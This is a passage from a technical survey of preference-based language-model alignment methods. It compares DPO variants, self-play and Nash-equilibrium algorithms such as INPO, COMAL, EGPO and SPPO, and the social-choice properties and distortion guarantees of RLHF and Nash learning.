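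In the game, too, a reward player restricted to simple or bounded rewards has less power than one that may use any reward a policy can express. In the table's 80% column, with preferred responses as the baseline, the direct loss removes y₃ entirely. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 3, the reward player could lower the probability of y₃ only to about 0.04 for small λ.

### The guarantee and the experiments

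Liu and colleagues compare the learned policy with any chosen competitor π. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the allowed rewards lie between 0 and R and include the true one. With N comparisons, and with λ and τ both shrinking as 1/√N, the competitor's lead in average true reward is, with high probability, at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π‖π_ref)] / (4√N).

Here ι grows slowly with the complexity of the reward class. The coverage coefficient C measures how large a reward's error on the gap between π and the baseline can be, relative to its typical error on the compared pairs. C depends on a single competitor, π, so the data do not have to cover every possible policy. If they cover a good policy well, the method will do about as well as that policy given enough data.

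The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative for a typical dataset. For R = 3, even with C = 1, ι = 1 and no KL term, the bound drops below the largest possible reward gap only after about 33,000 comparisons. In the theory, the weight on the supervised term, λτ, falls in proportion to 1/N, so the correction matters most when data are scarce.

Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They set λ to 0.005 and kept the other settings the same for DPO and RPO. GPT-4 judged the responses, including those for MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored from 1 to 10.

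| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison on held-out prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better every time, but by small margins. The direct comparisons used only 150 prompts each, so their standard error is about four percentage points. In a separate run on Gemma with a length-averaged supervised term, RPO reached 49.9% accuracy on GSM8K and DPO reached 45.3%, while a basic coding test showed no difference.

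Liu and colleagues also report that preferred responses kept a higher probability during RPO training, and interpret this as less overoptimisation. The supervised term directly rewards raising that probability, so the win rates are better evidence.

### SPIN: a game of imitation

The loss used in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also comes from a game and resembles DPO's, but SPIN uses no preferences. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) starts from a dataset of prompts with human-written responses. One player learns a score f that is high for human responses and low for those of the current model π_t. The other player then seeks a policy whose responses score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. Its best reply is proportional to π_t(y) exp(f(y)/τ).

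Chen and colleagues restrict the score to the form f(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_t(y)), which makes that best reply equal to π itself. A single language model can then play both parts. The new policy minimises

E[−log σ(τ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − τ log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)))],

where y comes from the human data and y′ from π_t. This is the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference and the human response always marked as the winner.

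The resemblance is exact in one respect. Let p_h be the distribution of human responses. Given a pair with one response from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is the human one as σ(ρ(y) − ρ(y′)), where ρ(y) = log(p_h(y)/π_t(y)). The labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is ρ, and DPO's closed form gives the next policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) (p_h(y)/π_t(y))^(1/τ).

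Chen and colleagues prove this formula and conclude that training stops only when the model matches the human distribution. Suppose that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, but that people wrote y₁ in only 30% of the examples. At SPIN's equilibrium, the model gives y₁ a probability of 0.3, regardless of what raters prefer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits the model's performance.

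Reaching the target also depends on τ. If each round trains to its exact optimum, the formula multiplies the gap in log-probability ratios between the model and the human data by 1 − 1/τ, so the gap shrinks only for τ > 1/2. At τ = 1 a single round reaches the target, but at τ = 0.25 a model that starts with π(y₁) = 0.5 moves to 0.03 and then to 0.999. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe unstable performance in SPIN training and note that its official code draws the model's responses from the two previous versions instead of one. Such overshooting is one possible cause of the instability, although real runs do not train each round to its optimum.

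Alami and colleagues add a KL penalty towards the original model π₀, so the reference becomes a mixture proportional to π_t^α π₀^(1−α). This also changes where training stops. Setting the new policy equal to the old one gives a geometric mixture of the human data and the original model, with a weight of 1/(1 + τ(1 − α)) on the human data.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if SPIN uses a linear loss instead of a logistic one and samples responses from the current policy, its expected updates are identical to those of supervised fine-tuning. The updates match because the term for the model's own responses averages to zero.

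With the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model that had already received supervised training on the same data. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. After the first round, it roughly matched a DPO model trained on 62,000 additional comparisons, and after the second it scored higher. The "human" responses came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI models, so the model was learning to imitate a stronger model more than people.

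### Pessimism without a reward player

Barla and colleagues return to preference data but replace the reward player with a group of policies. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, using a modified loss that shrinks the fitted reward gaps. Each policy implies a reward for every response. PEPO assigns each response the lowest of these rewards, and its final policy is the RLHF policy for the rewards assigned this way.

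The implied rewards need a common zero before PEPO can compare them, so it subtracts each policy's average implied reward over the responses in the other parts of the data. In the three-response example, two of the policies that minimise the DPO loss are (0.571, 0.143, 0.286) and (0.008, 0.002, 0.990). Without this subtraction, taking the lower of the two probabilities for each response and rescaling would give y₃ a probability of 0.97. After the subtraction, the policies agree on y₁ and y₂, and the first implies a far lower reward for y₃. The combined policy is therefore the same as the first, (0.571, 0.143, 0.286).

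This protection depends on the policies disagreeing. If they all overrate y₃, the minimum is also too high, and policies that start from the same model may well share their errors.

PEPO's guarantee, like that of Liu and colleagues, requires good coverage of only one competitor policy, π⋆. For a single prompt, the coverage measure is Σ π⋆(y)²/π_data(y), where π_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset. With three responses, if π_data = (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and π⋆ = (0.8, 0.2, 0), the measure is 1.37. The corresponding guarantees for plain DPO depend on the worst case over all policies, which here is 100. However, the PEPO bound applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses and grows with the number of responses, so it has little direct relevance to text.

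Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once it combined enough policies. At each method's best epoch, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | PEPO | DPO + supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 69.7% |
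| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 72.4% |

They attribute the difference to the unknown source of the data, arguing that the guarantee for DPO with a supervised term requires knowing either π_data or a baseline that π_data covers. Training with the preferred responses as the baseline requires only samples, which the dataset supplies, so this lack of knowledge weakens the guarantee more than it hinders training. PEPO also requires extra computation when the model is in use. Exact sampling from the combined policy draws responses from one member and rejects many of them, so the larger experiments combined the members' predictions token by token instead.

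## Which algorithms use these losses to reach the equilibrium, and how well do they do?

Training IPO to its optimum on data from the current policy gives the best reply to that policy, but repeated best replies can spiral away from the equilibrium. Several algorithms use the same kind of loss to take smaller steps. Minimising the loss in each round gives the next policy, and the sequence of policies approaches the equilibrium. Most of these algorithms have convergence proofs, but researchers have measured the distance to equilibrium only in small artificial games.

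### One mirror-descent step as a squared loss

Mirror descent raises a policy's payoff against a frozen copy of itself, while a KL term limits how far the policy moves. In the regularised preference game, the gradient of that payoff for response y is, up to a constant, the net payoff

g_t(y) = p(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)).

With step size η, the next policy maximises

Σ π(y) g_t(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

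This is the RLHF objective with g_t as the reward, π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as the temperature. The closed form is therefore

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)).

The first two factors form the geometric mixture m_t from Nash-MD. The only difference from Nash-MD is that the win rates here are against π_t instead of m_t.

Setting η = 1/τ gives the exact best reply. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.05, that means η = 20, and each round increases a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 69%. With η = 5, each round reduces the deviation by about 14%.

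Comparing two responses removes the normalising constant:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/m_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′)/m_t(y′)) = η(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y′ ≻ π_t)).

Azar and colleagues derived IPO from an equation of this form, with π_ref in place of m_t, μ in place of π_t and 1/τ in place of η. Their replacement of the win-rate difference by a single label works here too, provided that both responses are independent draws from π_t. The next policy then minimises

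(1/N) Σ (log(π(y_w)/m_t(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/m_t(y_l)) − η/2)².

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loss under the name INPO. Developers need only the log-probabilities of the rated responses under π_t and π_ref, so they don't have to sample from the mixture as they would with Nash-MD.

### What INPO guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that INPO's latest policy converges to the equilibrium π⋆ of the regularised game. If every step reaches its exact optimum, then

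KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆‖π_t) + 8C²η².

Here C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B bounds how far any log-probability differs from its reference value during training. If the step size shrinks over time, the distance after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the bound B in advance.

A later proof removes the bound and gives a faster rate. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) show that if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each exact step multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 250 steps, compared with about 80,000 under the bound for Nash-MD.

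The published INPO runs are far outside these conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained for only three rounds, using η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017, for which the later theorem allows a step size of only 0.003. At η = 200 the loss has a target gap of 100 for every comparison, so an exact fit would multiply the odds of the preferred response by e¹⁰⁰, though training probably stopped well short of that.

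The data also differed from the theory. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses and ran a knockout tournament to find the best and worst. They then compared these two directly and kept the pair only if the response chosen as best won. These pairs are not independent draws from π_t, so the argument for replacing the win-rate difference with a single label no longer applies.

### COMAL and the original game

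The equilibrium of the regularised game can lose to policies further from the reference. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for the equilibrium of the original game, without a penalty. COMAL solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. Each round gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(p(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

The win rates are against the new policy itself, which is why each round has to solve a game.

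To see why the rounds make progress, let ν be a von Neumann winner. Taking logarithms of the formula, multiplying by ν(y) − π_{t+1}(y) and summing over y gives

KL(ν‖π_{t+1}) = KL(ν‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) − (1/τ)(p(ν ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2).

The last bracket is never negative, because ν wins at least half its comparisons against any policy. The KL divergence from ν to the current policy therefore never rises, whatever the temperature. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.1, the rounds are:

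| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | KL divergence from the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.231 |
| 1 | (0.387, 0.129, 0.484) | 0.116 |
| 2 | (0.294, 0.078, 0.628) | 0.072 |
| 3 | (0.197, 0.075, 0.728) | 0.046 |
| 4 | (0.136, 0.096, 0.769) | 0.032 |

The first round gives the equilibrium of the regularised game, where INPO would stop. Later rounds overshoot and then spiral in towards (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

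Liu and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even if each round solves its game only approximately, as long as the error shrinks fast enough. Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption, which they call mild, fails whenever one response beats all the others, because the only equilibrium then always gives that response. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-response example, but COMAL still converges there, because each round at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of y₁ by e³, or about 20. The assumption is also hard to defend for real prompts, because a language model gives some probability to a great deal of nonsense.

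### Can DPO carry out such a step?

Liu and colleagues treat PPO, DPO, IPO and several other methods as solvers for the same subproblem. Each takes a policy π and a gradient g, and is meant to return the policy proportional to π(y) exp(ηg(y)). PPO can do this for any g that developers can evaluate. IPO can do it when g is the win rate against the policy that supplied the data, and the INPO loss also handles the gradient of the regularised game.

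DPO with reference π and temperature 1/η returns a policy proportional to π(y) exp(ηr̂(y)), where r̂ is the fitted Bradley–Terry reward. This matches the step exactly only if r̂ equals g up to a constant, so Liu and colleagues use DPO only for steps whose gradient is a Bradley–Terry reward. In the game with logit payoff, the gradient apart from its KL term is such a reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and using the mixture m_t as DPO's reference can account for the KL term. The preference game uses win rates instead, so DPO's step is generally inexact there even when a reward fits the preferences perfectly.

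Unless preferences are nearly certain, DPO behaves much like IPO at a quarter of the temperature, so one round of DPO nearly matches a mirror-descent step four times as large. In the cyclic example with uniform data, DPO's fitted reward for A is 0.417, compared with 0.4 for the larger step.

The result of repeating this step with DPO depends on the reference policy in its loss. If the reference is the mixture m_t, the rounds can stop only at the stationary policy of online DPO, which is usually not the equilibrium of the preference game at the same temperature. If the reference is the latest policy, and that policy gives every response some probability, a round leaves it unchanged only when all the fitted rewards are equal. Every response then wins exactly half its comparisons with the policy, so the policy is a von Neumann winner, but repeated DPO may never converge to it.

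Liu and colleagues tested these algorithms on three responses that beat one another in a cycle, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The equilibrium without regularisation gives the responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO cycled between nearly deterministic policies. Iterative IPO, which also replaces its reference policy each round, spiralled as well. INPO settled at the regularised equilibrium, and COMAL reached the original game's equilibrium, without regularisation.

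### Looking ahead with EGPO

COMAL's look-ahead is effective but requires an inner loop. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, approximates it with two steps. The first is an ordinary mirror-descent step to a provisional policy π_{t+½}. The second goes back to m_t and repeats the step with win rates against the provisional policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ π_{t+½})).

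When each response has its own score, each of EGPO's two steps is a single gradient step on a form of online IPO loss. EGPO therefore avoids a practical weakness of INPO, whose theory assumes that developers fully minimise a new loss in every round.

With exact updates, the KL divergence between the regularised game's equilibrium and EGPO's latest policy is multiplied by at most 1 − ητ at each step. Noise in the estimated win rates adds a constant error but does not slow convergence. For the original, unregularised game, Zhou and colleagues start from a uniform reference and set τ in proportion to the error they will accept. The number of steps the latest policy needs to get within that error of equilibrium is roughly inversely proportional to the error.

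The EGPO paper's comparison of methods lists a 1/T rate for INPO, but the proof in *COMAL* shows that the same update, computed exactly, also converges at a geometric rate. EGPO's theorem requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1) for K possible responses, a restriction that *COMAL*'s theorem lacks. This is harmless with three responses, but with a million responses and τ = 0.1, each step would reduce the bound on the distance to the equilibrium by only about one part in 20 million. A language model can produce far more than a million responses.

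The pairs in EGPO's loss should come from a uniform distribution over responses, but almost all text sampled this way would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

### A second anchor in Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues start from online IPO and prove that its latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium with high probability. The proof holds even when the policy has shared parameters, but it requires regularity conditions and a large enough τ. The best reply changes as the policy changes, and a weak penalty may not control that change.

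Nash Prox strengthens the KL penalty without changing the equilibrium. It keeps the penalty of weight τ towards π_ref and adds one of weight τ_target towards the target policy, a slowly moving copy of the policy being trained. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of weight τ + τ_target towards a geometric mixture of π_ref and the target policy. The training loss is therefore the online IPO loss with that mixture as the reference and a higher temperature. Once training converges, the policy and its copy are the same, so the extra penalty has no effect.

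In the cyclic example at τ = 0.05, setting τ_target to ten times τ raises the inner temperature to 0.55. Near the equilibrium, each best reply in the inner game would then reduce a deviation by about 85% instead of increasing it. However, each complete solution of the inner game brings the policy only about 10% closer to the equilibrium of the fixed game.

The proof covers a version that solves each inner game to a set accuracy before updating the target. The practical version updates the target continuously, using a moving average of the model's weights. Unlike COMAL, both versions are designed to reach the equilibrium of the regularised game, because π_ref never changes.

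### Average and latest policies

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) takes mirror-descent steps without any penalty towards π_ref. In the cyclic example with η = 5, each such step increases a small deviation from (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) by about 8%, so the latest policy moves away from that point. The average of all the policies still converges, because mirror descent does almost as well over time as any fixed response would have done against the same opponents. The policy plays against itself, so its average win rate is exactly one half, and no response can win much more than half the time against the average policy. For three responses and a suitable step size, a standard bound limits the best response's win rate against the average policy to at most about 52.3% after 1,000 steps.

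Because averaging is impractical for language models, developers deploy the latest model, to which SPPO's guarantee doesn't apply.

SPPO also fits log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to η(p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) instead of comparing pairs. This target is correct only if the logarithm of the normalising constant is η/2. With a uniform policy and η = 10 in the cyclic example, the target probabilities would sum to 1.36. Zhang and colleagues add that the number of comparisons needed to estimate win rates is proportional to the square of the number of sampled responses, while their tournament needs only 11 comparisons for eight responses.

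The table groups the methods by which part of the basic step they change. The convergence results assume exact updates or solutions accurate enough for the proofs to hold.

| Method | Change to the step | Which policy converges, and in which game |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Pairwise squared loss with m_t as the reference | Latest, regularised |
| COMAL | Makes each solution the new reference | Latest, original |
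| EGPO | Measures win rates against a provisional policy | Latest, regularised; original to a chosen accuracy |
| Nash Prox | Adds a penalty towards a slowly moving copy | Latest, regularised |
| SPPO | Drops π_ref and fits each response's win rate separately | Average, original |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Fits win rates with a logistic loss; the practical version uses DPO | Average, original |
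| Magnetic preference optimization | Keeps the whole KL penalty in each step, not just its gradient | Latest, regularised; original in the limit |
| RSPO | Adds a chosen penalty towards π_ref to SPPO's loss | Latest, game with that penalty |

RSPO's proof also assumes that training data always come from the current policy. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation gives each policy several opponents, which changes the game rather than the update step. The arguments above assume two players with constant-sum payoffs, so they do not automatically apply to this game.

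### Results on language models

The main experiments differ in almost every respect. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the other results are direct comparisons.

| Method | Model trained | Source of training preferences | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Preference model, 8 billion | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2; SPPO 32.8%, iterative DPO 28.5% |
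| COMAL | Qwen2, 1.5 billion | Preference model, 8 billion | Same preference model | 51.3% against INPO |
| EGPO | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Preference model, 2 billion | Same preference model | 51–53% against magnetic preference optimization |
| Nash Prox | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Preference model, 2 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 53.4% against online DPO, 56.3% against online IPO |
| RSPO | Mistral, 7 billion | PairRM, 0.4 billion | GPT-4 Turbo | 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2; SPPO 28.5% |

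Most of INPO's large lead over SPPO must come from the loss, the data selection or the settings, rather than from the KL penalty. INPO still scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2 without the penalty. At the same step size, INPO without the penalty and SPPO have exactly the same target for the next policy. The penalty improved scores on all three benchmarks, whether a preference model or a reward model supplied the comparisons, but by no more than about two percentage points. INPO's lead over SPPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 2.6 points when training started from Llama 3 Instruct, which had already been through preference training.

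Tang and colleagues (2026) found larger gains from regularisation when they compared RSPO with SPPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose by 6.9 points for Mistral, 4.9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.3 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Mistral, the best penalty combined both directions of the KL divergence. The penalty KL(π_ref‖π) shortened responses, while the usual KL(π‖π_ref) mainly raised the win rate before length correction. PairRM is small and easy to exploit, which may be why staying near the reference helped more here than for INPO.

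COMAL's 51.3% win rate against INPO is within sampling error of 50%, since the standard error with 805 prompts is about 1.8 points. Long runs give stronger evidence for updating the reference. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 42 iterations, and COMAL kept improving after INPO had begun to decline. However, they also reduced COMAL's step size when they changed the reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reference.

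### Did anyone measure the distance to equilibrium?

Zhou et al. and Tiapkin et al. tested algorithms in artificial games, where they could calculate a policy's gap, which is how much the best opponent would gain against it. In exact simulations, EGPO's gap shrank geometrically. Its advantage was greatest at a temperature of τ = 0.01, and ordinary mirror descent did about as well at higher temperatures. With neural-network policies, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, while EGPO's look-ahead did not stabilise training and online DPO diverged.

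The language-model experiments with INPO, COMAL, EGPO and Nash Prox do not measure how far the trained policy is from the equilibrium. They rely mainly on scores from model judges, although the INPO experiments also include standard tests such as GSM8K. One way to estimate the distance, which none of the four experiments tried, is to freeze the trained policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent's gain would be a lower bound on how much the best possible opponent could gain.

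COMAL's comparisons come nearest to testing whether a policy is an equilibrium, because the judge is the same preference model that defines the game. COMAL won more than half its comparisons with each of six other trained models, which is consistent with its being an equilibrium policy of the original game. However, none of the six was trained against COMAL, so a specialised opponent might still beat it. When the judge is a different model, as for INPO and Nash Prox, even an exact equilibrium policy could lose.

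Distance and win rate can also rank methods differently. In experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO failed in the artificial game but beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons on the language model. If the methods shared a temperature, we should expect online DPO to fail to some extent in the game, because it has a different stopping point.

Zhou and colleagues argue that their results show non-transitive preferences, because magnetic preference optimization had a lower win rate against the reference model than Nash-MD did but beat Nash-MD in 51% to 54% of direct comparisons. However, both methods beat the reference, so the results contain no cycle and fit a ranking of magnetic preference optimization first, Nash-MD second and the reference last.

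## When do the equilibrium and the reward-based policy differ, and does it matter?

The case for the equilibrium is mostly theoretical. The equilibrium reflects majority choices that a fitted reward can get wrong, and it guarantees a minimum level of average user satisfaction. However, it does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences, and much of the evidence for cyclic preferences may be noise.

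### When the majority's choice has the lower reward

RLHF can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority, even when preferences contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters. Two of them rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Three of the five prefer y₃ to each alternative, so y₃ is the Condorcet winner. But all five prefer y₁ to y₂, which gives y₁ the highest win rate against a uniform opponent, 0.633 compared with 0.567 for y₃. The fitted reward therefore ranks y₁ first. Without a KL penalty, RLHF, DPO and IPO would always answer y₁, while the preference game's equilibrium policy always answers y₃.

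Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair is tied, some reward ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Here, rewards of 2 for y₃, 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂ satisfy this condition. RLHF doesn't find them because it fits its reward to win rates, not majorities.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. In the cyclic example it contains all three responses. Liu and colleagues prove that without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set. To see why, suppose a policy sometimes answers from outside the set. An opponent could copy the policy but leave out those answers. It would win half the time against the policy's answers from the Smith set and more than half the time against the rest,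 so the original policy can't be an equilibrium.

### Where this advantage comes from

Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs Ψ preserve these properties when the opponent learns. The unpenalised game always selects a Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when Ψ(q) < Ψ(1/2) for every q below 1/2 and Ψ(q) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every q above it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, selecting only from the Smith set also requires

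Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every q.

A win must therefore add as much to the payoff as the corresponding loss subtracts. The identity and the logit both satisfy this condition.

The logarithm, Ψ(q) = log q, selects a Condorcet winner when one exists but can fail badly when there is none. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and a fourth loses to each of them 51% to 49%. Against an opponent who mixes the three evenly, the fourth response has a payoff of log 0.49 ≈ −0.71, while each of the others averages −1.03 because it loses to one of the three 90% of the time. The first player's equilibrium policy is to always give the fourth response, even though it loses to all the others.

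The Smith-set advantage comes from the learning opponent, not from the identity payoff. IPO uses the identity payoff against a fixed opponent and still puts y₁ first in the five-rater example. Online DPO uses neither payoff exactly, but its stationary policy approaches a von Neumann winner as the temperature falls, so in the limit it also selects from the Smith set.

A preference model's probability that response A beats response B and its probability that B beats A must also sum to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use do not guarantee this. Developers can fix it by running the model in both orders and averaging the two estimates of the probability that A beats B.

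### What the KL penalty changes

These theorems concern games without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, even if it is outside the Smith set. In the preference game, the odds between two responses differ from their odds under the reference policy by at most a factor of e^(1/τ).

A Condorcet winner can therefore stay rare. If the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 1% and the only other response 99%, and raters prefer the winner 60% of the time, its equilibrium probability at τ = 0.1 is only 2.7%.

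The temperature can also change which response comes first. In the five-rater example with a uniform reference and uniform data, the policies are:

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or offline DPO, τ = 0.4 | 0.672 | 0.014 | 0.314 |
| Preference game, τ = 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.643 |

The advantage of y₁ is that it always beats y₂, which matters less as the policy produces y₂ less often. y₃ has a higher win rate than y₁ only when the probability of y₂ is below 0.2, which happens at temperatures below about 0.43. At higher temperatures, the equilibrium also puts y₁ first.

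In a comparison of the two policies in the table, raters would prefer the equilibrium policy's response 51.8% of the time. Without the penalty, they would prefer it 60% of the time.

### How likely are cycles in theory?

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. They assume that each rater independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses from the same distribution. In the simplest version, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response y has a positive weight λ(y), and a rater builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

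If the weights stay within fixed limits and the number of raters is fixed at three or more, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three raters.

But these cycles come from the small number of raters. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ(y), so the preferences of the whole population contain no cycle. A panel of three raters can still produce a cycle because each majority depends on only three votes. For example, a response whose λ is ten times that of every rival beats any given rival on such a panel 97.7% of the time, so with 1,000 rivals it will very probably lose to at least one.

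The result is therefore relevant if developers want to satisfy a particular small panel of raters. If they use the raters as a sample of a larger population, the same assumptions support using a reward model.

Liu and colleagues also simulate populations that rank three responses, choosing the share of each of the six possible rankings at random. About 6% of these populations have cyclic majorities. These cycles reflect real disagreement in the population, but there is little reason to think that actual raters' rankings are distributed like the simulated ones.

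### A guarantee for average utility

A different argument for the equilibrium is based on users' average satisfaction. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ (β in the paper) measures how reliably users choose the response they value more. The population as a whole generally doesn't follow a Bradley–Terry model, even though each user does.

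The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With unlimited comparisons, the bounds use the quantity

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
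|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and offline DPO | At most D²; at least about κ for large κ | Can grow exponentially with κ |

If a user chooses a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Without a KL limit, RLHF is guaranteed a distortion of at most 5.5, which means it achieves at least about 18% of the best possible average utility.

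The proof for Nash learning is short. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, a user's probability of preferring x to y, minus 1/2, is at most

(κ/4)u(x) − (σ(κ) − 1/2)u(y).

The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy inside the KL limit. Averaging the bound over users and responses gives

0 ≤ (κ/4)V_eq − (σ(κ) − 1/2)V_best,

where V_eq and V_best are the two policies' average utilities. Rearranging gives V_best/V_eq ≤ D.

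The result carries over to a KL penalty. In the regularised preference game, the equilibrium policy π⋆ receives at least 1/2 against any policy π, so

p(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ[KL(π⋆‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)].

The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons with any policy that is no further from the reference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states this guarantee for any reference policy and any penalty strength. The guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because a policy that stays close to the reference is compared only with others that are at least as close. Gölz and colleagues note that a method that always returned the reference policy would score a perfect 1 on this measure.

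Unlike the Smith-set result, this proof needs the identity payoff, which ensures that the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons. With the logit payoff, it can lose slightly more than half.

### How RLHF and DPO can do much worse

The exponential bound for RLHF and DPO depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy. A version of the construction with κ = 4.6 has three responses, a, b and c. These responses have utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1 for 95% of users, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 5%. The reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy choose freely between a and b but keeps it from raising c's probability by much.

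The average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.05 for b, and users prefer a to b 70% of the time. But if 98% of the sampled responses are c, almost all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, and b wins 5.9% of these while a wins 5.1%. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, so RLHF and DPO move almost all the probability to b, although a would give users about four times as much utility on average.

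If developers can also choose which responses to pair, instead of drawing the two independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the data come from the reference policy itself, as in the original DPO recipe.

### What the equilibrium leaves out

Comparisons contain little information about how strongly people care. Suppose 18% of users have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response, and the other 82% have a utility of 0 for a and 0.1 for every other response. With κ = 4.6, users prefer a in 49.6% of comparisons with any given alternative. The unpenalised equilibrium policy never produces a, although a's average utility of 0.18 is more than twice that of any other response.

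RLHF would make the same mistake. Gölz and colleagues study populations of this kind in which the groups are balanced so that every comparison is even. They use them to prove that, when there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D from one comparison per user. The equilibrium is therefore the best option by this standard, but it cannot recover information that the comparisons lack.

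A policy that does well on average can still give some users poor results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not subgroups within it.

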